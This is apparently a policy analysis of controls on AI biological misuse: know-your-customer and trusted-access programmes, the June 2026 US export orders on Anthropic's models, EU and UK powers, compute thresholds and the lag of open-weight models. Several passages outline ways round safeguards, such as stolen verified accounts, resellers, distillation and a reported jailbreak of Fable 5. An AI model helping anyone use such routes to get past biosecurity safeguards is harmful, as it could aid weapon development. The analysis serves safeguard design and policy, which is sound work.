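Anthropic has designed a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to allow monitoring while respecting customers' wish for secrecy. The records stay on cloud systems that the customer controls, and by default the customer carries out any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible businesses can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

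This arrangement should work well against a rogue employee, because the employer has a strong incentive to find out what that person is doing and knows the projects better than an AI company would. It would be nearly useless if the employer were running the dangerous project. For advanced biology, a developer could require the customer to give an independent reviewer access to its records, or the developer could keep an encrypted copy that it could open only after agreed warning signs appeared.

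An auditor would find little to check in most of these programmes, because their published terms seldom commit the company to a particular standard. For example, none of the terms in the table includes a fixed renewal date. With clearer commitments, an auditor could submit applications from invented scientists with forged credentials and count how many the company approved. The auditor could also check how quickly people lost access after they left their jobs. These results would be much better evidence about KYC than the comparison with banks.

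### How people get past the checks

Trusted insiders pass know-your-customer checks because everything they say about themselves is true. Feldman and colleagues describe an affiliated scientist who uses a model for legitimate work while slowly testing its limits or gathering knowledge for another purpose. Monitoring may detect this if the scientist strays far from the stated project, but someone who already studies a dangerous virus has little need to do so. Institutions can make misuse harder by requiring two people to approve sensitive tasks and by regularly reviewing who still needs access. An insider would then have to deceive colleagues as well as evade monitoring software, though these measures can't reveal a person's intentions.

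A state can give its scientists real jobs, real laboratories and official letters of support, or set up a front institution with a harmless name. Feldman and colleagues accept that KYC is not a complete defence against well-resourced states, though they note that financial investigators have ways of detecting people who hide behind complex ownership. Those methods may expose a front company, but they will not help with a genuine university that does secret work for its government. Sanctions lists cover only institutions that someone has already identified.

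Someone can get around the initial checks by stealing the account of a virologist the company has already verified. OpenAI requires customers to report a suspected break-in within 24 hours, but the 24 hours begin only when the customer suspects one. More frequent checks, such as requiring a physical security key at each login, would stop many thieves. They would be less effective if the virologist willingly handed over the key or if the thief had taken control of the virologist's computer.

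Resellers are a more organised version of the same problem. One verified customer can pass requests from many unverified people through a single account, as the relay in Anthropic's orthopoxvirus case did. OpenAI's ban on sharing GPT-Rosalind access gives it grounds to close such an account, but OpenAI must first detect the sharing. Signs would include activity around the clock, sudden changes in language or subject, and far more requests than one laboratory could plausibly need.

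Anthropic reports that people who copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers often use thousands of fake accounts. Identity checks would make each account more expensive and make it harder for banned users to return under new identities. The added expense might stop someone who needs thousands of accounts, but the checks would deter a biological attacker less, because one account might be enough.

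Some safeguards should stay on even for vetted users. A vaccine researcher rarely needs help weaponising a virus, and OpenAI's special access programme still blocks such help for everyone. These blocks limit what a determined insider or a state could gain after passing the vetting.

### Who is shut out

KYC also excludes people who would use the models well. Feldman and colleagues think the burden on researchers would be small, because most already need approval for grants and laboratory work. They also argue that people without an institutional affiliation have little reason to use tools that could design a dangerous pathogen, just as they should not work unsupervised with live pathogens.

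This view is reasonable for the most dangerous tools, but less convincing when companies put most professional biology behind the same barrier. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company limits biology and chemistry researchers to its weaker models for now. The difference may be considerable. Anthropic reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to chosen targets did so in laboratory tests by outside organisations, compared with a typical 10–15%. An independent scientist who cannot get verified would lose that advantage even for work unrelated to pathogens.

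Tiered access may most disadvantage researchers in poorer countries. Criteria such as a formal biosafety committee, American research funding or an existing relationship with the host favour rich universities. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind accepts only American universities. A laboratory near the start of an outbreak might have the first samples and the most urgent need for help, but no time to complete a long application.

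Sponsorship would solve part of the problem. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution vouch for visiting scholars and independent researchers, provided it also supervised them and accepted the consequences of misuse. They treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. This seems unfair to people who lack connections, since a cautious university has little to gain by risking its own access for a stranger.

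Companies could instead let regional public health agencies or scientific academies vouch for laboratories, and approve those laboratories before an emergency so that they are ready to respond. Rosalind Biodefense already accepts applications from around the world. Anthropic's support for scientists includes a simple form of delegated trust, in which the head of an academic or non-profit laboratory, once verified, can add other lab members to a discounted subscription. The subscription does not unlock advanced biology, so the consequences of a mistake are smaller.

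Rejected applicants also need a way to correct errors. OpenAI does not give detailed feedback on unsuccessful Rosalind Biodefense proposals because it receives so many, though applicants may revise and resubmit them. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and review times to each host. These arrangements would be acceptable for an ordinary commercial product, but they are harder to defend if a few companies control tools that scientists need to compete, and harder still if those companies share their lists of excluded people. Published criteria, a reason for each refusal and a deadline for appeals would cost little compared with the vetting.

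### Checks on people who rent computing power

KYC can also apply to companies that rent out computers for training AI models. Their customers are developers, and the aim is to identify who is building a powerful model before anyone can use it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require such checks. In 2023, American cloud providers did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI computing.

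The checks would apply to customers whose total computing operations exceed a threshold. Cloud companies already record customers' hours of chip use for billing, and they can estimate operations from those records without reading the customers' data. For customers above the threshold, the companies would verify identity, keep records, look for fraud and report those who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The government would revise the threshold as training methods became more efficient.

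Egan and Heim were partly trying to close a gap in American export controls, which restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but still allowed Chinese organisations to use the same chips through the cloud. They opposed a complete ban on such access because customers might move to non-American suppliers, and the United States would then lose both the business and the oversight. Renting out chips also gives the government more control than selling them, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.

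A customer could try to stay below the threshold by dividing the work between several cloud companies. To prevent this, providers would have to compare records, and Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on how to do so without breaking antitrust law. They also want other countries to adopt similar rules so that customers cannot avoid the rules by renting computers abroad.

This kind of KYC would do little about most of the biological misuse that checks on model users are meant to catch. Egan and Heim focus mainly on training the most capable models and leave everyday use out of their proposal. The cloud company's checks would not cover someone who asks a hosted model about a virus, because that person is not its customer. The threshold would also miss someone who retrained an open biological model, since this cost Maiwald and colleagues under $80. Lowering the threshold enough to include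 such small jobs would mean vetting huge numbers of ordinary cloud customers, and providers could not tell from the bill alone which of them were working on viruses.

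## Government orders on who may use a model

Companies that run trusted access programmes choose which scientists to admit and can change their criteria at any time. A government can take over that choice and decide who may use a model, or whether anyone may. The US government did this to two companies in June 2026. Its stated concern was hacking, not biology, and it relied mainly on an export law that Congress had not written with AI models in mind.

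### What each order needs and when it acts

| Measure | When it acts | Authority it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Before release, while the developer can still change the model | The developer's consent, or a law that compels access |
| Licensing | Before training or before release | A law that forbids the activity without a licence |
| Limits on eligible users | At release or later, for hosted models | The developer's agreement, a law or a licence condition |
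| Export rules | When controlled goods, software or information reach a foreigner | An export law, and a finding that the transfer counts as an export |
| Withdrawal from the market | After release | A law that lets officials suspend or recall a product |

Testing gives officials information but no power to stop a release. Licensing is stronger because developers cannot release a model until they have satisfied the regulator. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* proposes licences for training runs above a set amount of computing. It also proposes letting the regulator pause a release if a model's capabilities cross a preset threshold. The pause would apply only to wide release, not to training or testing.

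With an open-weight model, none of these orders can do much after release.

### The events of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary review of the most capable models. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then offer the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an abandoned draft from May would have allowed 90 days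 of access, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national anywhere, including foreign employees of Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

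*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious the problem was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Alex Stamos, a security specialist at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of the research behind the complaint and also found no risk beyond what other public models already posed.

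On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but left the requirement for Fable 5 in place, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Officials may have trusted the partners more than they trusted Fable 5's filters. The partners were a small group of organisations that defend critical infrastructure, whereas Fable 5 was the public version and depended on safeguards that the government believed someone had broken.

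On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The government had requested this without using any formal power. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

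The Commerce Department dropped its controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after the company agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. According to Anthropic, as reported in the Free Press Journal, the department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that was the centre's view of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the government had to withdraw the model while Anthropic improved them.

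### Whether using a model counts as an export

American export rules cover information as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An engineer who hands a model's weights to a Canadian colleague in San Francisco may therefore need a licence. But someone who types a question into a hosted model does not receive its weights.

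The government had previously held that remote use of software is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

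The department could argue that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this closely to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover finished programs. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign national. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

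### How much carries over to biology

Export law may fit biology better than it fitted the June case. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not specify which controlled items the models could help someone develop or use. For biology, officials could name those items. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the rules already cover proprietary information about producing certain pathogens and toxins, including Nipah virus and ricin. Published information is exempt, but a model might combine public facts into new information that is not exempt.

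On this reading, a particular answer could be an export even if access to the model is not. That would support an order to block certain answers to foreign users more easily than an order to turn off the whole model. A biology classifier does roughly this kind of blocking. An order limited to foreign users would not affect an attacker who was an American citizen. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

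A short delay also helps less in biology than in cybersecurity. Software defenders who get a model a month before everyone else can use it to find and fix flaws in their software. Vaccine researchers could begin useful work in that month, but they could not protect a population that quickly. A restriction on a model with dangerous biological abilities might therefore have to last for years, which would be much harder to justify on uncertain evidence.

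Good evidence of biological risk also takes longer to collect. Anthropic could check the June complaint by trying other models on the same code, but the laboratory trial of novices lasted eight weeks, almost twice the 30 days in the executive order. Officials reviewing a model for this risk would therefore have to rely on written tests and expert judgement, or on trials that the developer had already run.

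Export rules can hinder those tests. Many of the leading biosecurity experts are not American, and showing them a model's dangerous answers may count as a deemed export. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a licence can take a month or more, while developers try to finish testing in weeks. A developer can wait for the licence, leave the foreign experts out, or risk breaking the law. The general export rules are fairly flexible about experts from allied countries. But separate rules for biological agents designed or modified for military use require a developer to get permission to share controlled data even with a British or Canadian specialist.

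OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for a general authorisation to test models for biological and similar risks. Bloomfield and colleagues would exempt approved organisations if they screened their staff, kept records and accepted audits. Such an exemption seems an easy improvement, because it would improve testing without loosening control over what the public can obtain from a model. Rozenshtein sees a similar problem in the June order, which could have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw. The exemptions of 26 June covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5.

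### A review that outsiders cannot read

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished its voluntary review framework by the 1 August deadline but refused to say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for it to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read the framework, while officials had largely left out developers of open-source models.

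CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and its chief executive called the process "productive". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

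It is also unclear whether the review covers biology. The executive order calls only for a test of cyber capabilities. A general-purpose model that is good at biology will often be good at hacking too, so it might qualify for review but not be tested on biology. A specialised model of DNA or proteins would probably not qualify.

The government has reason to keep detailed biological test questions secret, because they could help an attacker, and a developer that knew them could train its model to do well on them. It could still publish the subjects it tests and the rule for choosing which models to test. Tech Policy Press similarly suggests classified tests with a public threshold based on computing or capability, so that developers know whether they are due for review.

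On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House in which they agreed to monitor their models in areas that include biosecurity, and to accept outside checks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary and covers companies' internal controls, not who may use a model.

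### Market powers in Europe and testing in Britain

The European Commission has a clearer legal basis for ordering a model's withdrawal. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model and test it. Under Article 93, it can also require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model, or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU Code of Practice includes biological weapons among the risks that developers should assess.

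A provider would know much more about such an order in advance than Anthropic did in June. The Act sets out the grounds and gives the provider a chance to respond, and the EU's courts can review the outcome. This process would probably take longer than the few hours in which Fable 5 disappeared, and the delay could matter if a jailbreak were already spreading. European law also leaves open how much risk is too much, so the Commission would have to decide. The power applies only within the EU, so a recall could end sales of a hosted model in Europe while people elsewhere kept using it, and an attack that began elsewhere could still reach Europe.

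Britain is funding testing. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab, part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, is meant to use AI to speed up medical research and to make sure AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, according to Hindustan Times. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to both its general models and its specialised science models. Public scientists could then examine the specialised models, a kind that the American review seems to miss.

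Neither job includes the power to stop a release, so if the lab found a serious danger, it would still depend on the developer or another government to act. If the companies meet their commitments in full, they will also supply two-thirds of the lab's resources, and a lab that relies on developers for money and access has a reason to avoid offending them. Published results and funding agreed years ahead would reduce that pressure. Even so, public testers can give a government an opinion that does not come from the developer or one of its competitors, which it badly needs before it issues an order.

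### How the United States licenses work with pathogens

For decades, American laboratories have needed government approval to work with the most dangerous pathogens. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory that wants to keep or use a listed agent, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. The FBI checks the people who will have access against criminal, terrorism and other records. Inspectors visit the laboratory, which must keep an inventory and report any theft, loss or release.

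*Catching Bugs*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats the programme as a precedent for licensing AI during development. Under the programme, a laboratory needs approval before it starts work, not just before it sells a product. A similar rule for AI would cover dangers that arise while a model is still inside the company, such as theft of the weights or misuse by staff.

The paper also uses the programme to warn against rules that work as checklists instead of responding to the actual risk. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a laboratory has locks, logs and training certificates, and still miss a procedure that does not work. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had been sending out live anthrax for years. Its staff irradiated the samples to kill the bacteria and then tested them, but neither step was reliable. An AI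 developer could likewise satisfy every item on a regulator's list with a classifier, an identity check and a signed test report, even if a simple change of wording got past the classifier.

Models differ from pathogens in ways that affect nearly every part of the programme. A pathogen has to be grown, stored and transported, which gives inspectors something to look for. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Officials can order a laboratory to destroy its samples, but they cannot find and delete every downloaded copy of a file. The FBI can check a laboratory's staff, but a model can have far more users. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

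A hosted model is easier to control than a pathogen in two respects. A user who loses access to the model keeps only the answers already received, but a virologist who takes a sample home no longer needs the laboratory. The developer can also see every request, while inspectors see a laboratory only occasionally.

The programme therefore seems most useful as a template for vetting two small groups: employees who can copy a developer's weights or use its models without safeguards, and scientists whom companies allow to use their models for advanced biology. Government background checks on these people would draw on records that a company cannot see, and would be far less intrusive than checks on every user.

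### Secrecy, favouritism and mistakes

The June orders gave officials great power over individual companies. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the export order and the secret review together amount to licensing without a law. In its hypothetical example, an administration lets one party use a new model before an election and denies it to the other. The James Madison Institute, which favours free markets, makes a similar complaint from the other side of politics. If a developer cannot earn anything from a model until the White House approves it, officials can demand concessions that have nothing to do with safety.

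Anthropic had reason to suspect favouritism. It was already in court with the Pentagon, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later weakens the suspicion, though it was a request rather than a ban like the one on Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell whether there was favouritism, because the government has published neither its standards nor its findings. A published standard would let a court compare two cases, though it would not prevent every abuse.

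Officials can also be wrong, and a mistaken order takes a useful tool from many people at once. CEPA, a foreign policy institute, argues that the June shutdown hurt people who defend computer systems. European politicians concluded that they should depend less on American models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Biologists probably lost little, since Fable 5 was then blocking almost all biology questions. They would lose more from a similar order now that Anthropic gives vetted life scientists fuller access through Mythos 5.1. An order during an outbreak could interrupt work on a vaccine.

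The best reply to these objections is that voluntary restraint may not last. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely, no regulator could have forced it to hold back. Just Security points out that the next company might choose differently, or publish its model's weights. Anthropic itself had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy that February. If an outbreak could kill millions, a government has good reason not to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw.

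This supports giving governments a power to block releases, but not the way the US government used its powers in June. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory outside testing of models for biological weapons risks and other dangers, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

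A temporary restriction would come too late for an open-weight model. Tech Policy Press published an argument for including such models in the American review. Because users could remove a model's safeguards, reviewers would have to test what it could do without them.

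## How methods of development change what each control can reach

A government order, an audit or an identity check works only if someone can find and influence the company behind a dangerous model. That is easiest when few companies can afford to make such models and those companies run them on their own computers. Researchers use the term "development paradigm" for the prevailing way of producing capable models, including the computing power, data and methods it needs. When the paradigm changes, a control may stop working even if the law and the danger stay the same.

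### Very large training runs

For several years, the most reliable way to improve a language model was to enlarge its pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why this suited regulators. Developers could roughly predict a model's performance from the computing power and data they put into it. Each improvement also needed more electricity and advanced chips, which were scarce, so officials could see who was attempting one and prepare for the result.

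Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025 that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that five to ten American firms produced them. A government can audit firms like these within its jurisdiction, make them check their users, and order them to withdraw a model.

Lawmakers have often used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, to decide which AI developers to regulate. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶ for general models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Illinois also uses 10²⁶.

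A compute threshold lets the law require tests before anyone knows what a model can do, because developers know roughly how much computation they will use before training begins. But computation is only a proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research has shown that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are especially likely to be catastrophic.

### Why o1-mini undermined the thresholds

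In September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released the models o1 and o1-mini. OpenAI had trained them to reason at length before answering by using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.

The smaller model, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that it would almost certainly have fallen below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047. They cite a Microsoft research estimate of about 100 billion parameters, which they warn could be wrong. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. A law that relied on the threshold alone could have covered a large, mediocre model and missed a small one that was better at the tasks officials cared about.

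Part of the gain came from a stage of training that used relatively little computing power. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, pretraining took roughly 99% of a model's training computation. By 2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10–20%, still far less than pretraining. A company that could not afford the largest training runs could therefore start from a good existing model and improve it considerably. Other developers, including Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, soon copied the approach.

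The rest of the gain came after training. A reasoning model usually does better when it has longer to work on a question, and a threshold on training computation does not count this later computation. A safety test that allows a model one minute per biology problem could therefore understate what it can do in an hour. An auditor should test a hosted model with at least as much reasoning time as its customers can buy. The developer can also cap reasoning time for biology questions, but nobody can enforce a cap on a downloaded copy.

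Individuals can afford longer reasoning. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports estimates by Britain's AI Security Institute for a simulated cyberattack that used 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, it cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures are for a cyberattack, and a biological project would also have large laboratory costs, but they suggest that the price of using a model will deter hardly anyone.

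The new methods also make computation harder to count. Developers use existing models to write practice problems for new ones, and lawmakers have to decide whether that computation counts. They also have to decide how to treat training runs that fail and restart, and a small model built on a technique that a much larger model discovered. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could settle each of these questions, but they worry that different states would settle them differently and that developers would arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

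### The threshold as a first filter

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after o1 appeared, defends compute thresholds as the first of two steps. The government would use them to decide which models to test for dangerous abilities, and would restrict a model only if the tests found such abilities. Without such a filter, every start-up would have to pay for expensive evaluations of models that were very unlikely to be dangerous. Alternatives such as counting a model's users work only after release.

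For o1, the article suggests counting the computation used for reinforcement learning and perhaps for reasoning, or extending the law to any model about as capable as those above the threshold. It calls the second option "a bit of a fudge", because someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing it.

This defence is persuasive for the first model to reach a dangerous level of ability, which will probably come from a company that spends heavily, but less so for later models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone has been able to download since April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is just under the European threshold and about a tenth of the American one. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, also below the American threshold.

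The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training used less computation than the threshold. But officials must first notice the model. Caputo expects that to become harder as more companies find ways to reach the frontier, and recommends monitoring inputs besides training computation, such as data, computation used for reasoning, and new algorithms.

Transformer leaves open whether thresholds should rise over time, to follow the frontier, or fall as smaller models become capable. The argument for lowering them is stronger for biological weapons, because a model's help in making a weapon is just as dangerous when ten better models exist. A low threshold would cover many developers with little money, so the first test for models below the current threshold would have to be short and cheap. A government could supply a standard set of biology questions and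 require a full evaluation only from developers whose models scored highly.

### Copied, downloaded and specialised models

Distillation means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers so that it acquires some of the stronger model's ability. When DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models distilled from it. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a billion tokens of answers from a hosted model would cost $10,000. Training and engineering would add to this, but the total could still be a tiny fraction of what the original developer spent.

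The original developer can slow this kind of copying by verifying its customers and looking for accounts that ask questions on an industrial scale. A biology classifier keeps most hazardous answers out of the copied material, but the smaller model can still learn to reason better in general, and a user could apply that skill to biology. The copier may be too small for any existing law on frontier developers to cover.

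Any developer can release a model's weights at almost no cost, but running the model can cost much more. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models needs 16 GB of memory, which many home computers have, and the larger needs a single 80 GB chip. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips. Commey notes that most people can download a model of that size but cannot use it.

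People who lack the chips to run a large open-weight model can still rent access from a company that has them. That company can log requests, run a classifier and check identities, as the original developer can, and a government could require it to. For the largest open-weight models, these controls would cover many of the people the uplift trials are about, though not a state or a rich organisation with its own hardware. This may not last, since a distilled version could soon run on one chip.

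Developing a small biological AI model does not require a frontier company or much money, as Maiwald and colleagues showed with their cheap retraining. The revoked threshold of 10²³ operations would have covered some of the largest biological models, but a low threshold does not help with a tool that is dangerous because of its unusual data rather than its size.

| Method | Who can do it | Rough cost | Audits | Access checks | Government orders |
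|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large training runs | Five to ten American firms in 2025, and some abroad | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Effective where the law requires them | Effective if the model is hosted | Effective within the government's jurisdiction |
| Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | Developers with a good base model; any customer can buy longer reasoning | A fraction of pretraining; a dollar to $85 for one long task | Effective only if the developer is large enough for the law to cover | Effective if the model is hosted | Effective if the model is hosted |
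| Copying into smaller models | Anyone with enough answers from a stronger model and the engineering skill | Possibly tens of thousands of dollars | Rarely apply to the copier | Can slow copying from the stronger model | Hard to enforce against unknown or foreign copiers |
| Open-weight release | Any developer with a trained model | Almost nothing to release; one home computer to 64 chips to run | Useful before release | Possible only at companies that host copies | Effective before release; afterwards only against hosts and distributors |
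| Small biological models | University groups and small companies | Under $80 to retrain one; more to build one | Probably not required by current state laws | Effective if the model is hosted | Possible through rules on funding or data |

### How far open-weight models lag

The time between a hosted model's release and the arrival of an equally capable open-weight model limits how long access checks can protect the public. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months so far that year. It compared models on an index that combines many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag is six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the leading model.

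Other estimates are similar. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Bengio and colleagues estimate that closed models lead by less than a year.

The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though part of that difference could come from outside companies running the open-weight models badly. Epoch AI's method also leaves out models that companies have built but not released, such as Anthropic's restricted models. This omission matters because developers may hold back the most dangerous abilities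 longest.

It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by its measure the lag has grown slightly. Commey reports that in cybersecurity, the AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months in 2025.

The fall in training costs is easier to see. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 and scores 126 on the index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, used just over a quarter as much computation and scores 148. The comparison leaves out failed experiments and any help from distillation, so the saving in money may have been smaller. But a developer on a modest budget can now far exceed what only a leading company could do in 2023.

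None of these estimates is about biology, where the little direct evidence suggests a shorter lag. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its August 2025 release. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the open-weight model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. By contrast, on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, gpt-oss-120b scored slightly below o1, which was then nearly eight months old.

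A single test is weak evidence of a trend. The best models were already within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so a better model may have had little room to score higher. Longer tasks that require planning experiments and recovering from mistakes could show a wider gap. A developer that filters virology out of its open-weight models would also lengthen the lag in biology, at least until someone retrained them.

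The idea of a lag hardly applies to specialised biological models. Developers published Evo 2, one of the most capable, for anyone to download, so there was no period when it was available only through a hosted service and a government could have acted.

### Dangerous models behind the frontier

A lag of a few months poses a difficulty for entity-based regulation, which covers only the largest developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves write that rules for the leading companies may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread until models well behind the frontier can help many people make biological weapons.

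They maintain that such rules would still be necessary because the leading companies would go on creating new dangers, which society would need to learn about early. That is a good reason to keep the rules, but the rules would not reduce the danger from older models. A company could follow its framework perfectly while someone used a year-old downloaded model that nobody supervised.

For those models, Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a second set of entity-based rules, aimed at the developers just behind the leaders. This could work while there were few enough of these developers to supervise, but they doubt that would last. Once there were too many, a government might have to restrict the use and possession of powerful models. They warn that this would seriously endanger personal liberty, and doubt that it would work for long without intensive cooperation between countries.

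The doubts about banning possession seem right. To enforce a ban, police would have to search private computers for files that look like any others, and most of the people they caught would be hobbyists and researchers. A narrower law could forbid companies to host or distribute a particular model once tests had shown it to be dangerous. This would intrude on far fewer people. It would not remove existing copies, but it would make the model harder to find and run, which matters most for novices.

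Neither law would apply abroad, where many of the best open-weight models come from. Commey points out that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. China's rules cover public AI services inside the country and give the government no way to recall copies elsewhere. The government may be reconsidering its support for open models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI the day after Kimi K3's release but voiced concern about the technology's advance in the same speech.

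Ball and Ramakrishnan's remaining answer is resilience. They call for massive investment so that critical infrastructure can withstand attackers who have powerful AI, and they expect defenders to need frontier models for this. Resilience does not depend on knowing who has a model or where it came from, so a change in how models are developed does not weaken it. But it is slower in biology than in computing, because a vaccine takes much longer to deliver than a software fix.

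### What a temporary restriction buys

Suppose a hosted developer's tests show that its new model can give dangerous help with biology that no earlier model could. The government orders the developer to limit that help to vetted users. The dates below are invented but roughly match the estimates of the lag.

| Month | What happens | Who can get the dangerous help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect before public release | Vetted users |
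| 2 | A rival hosted developer reaches the same level | Vetted users, if the order also covers the rival; otherwise the public |
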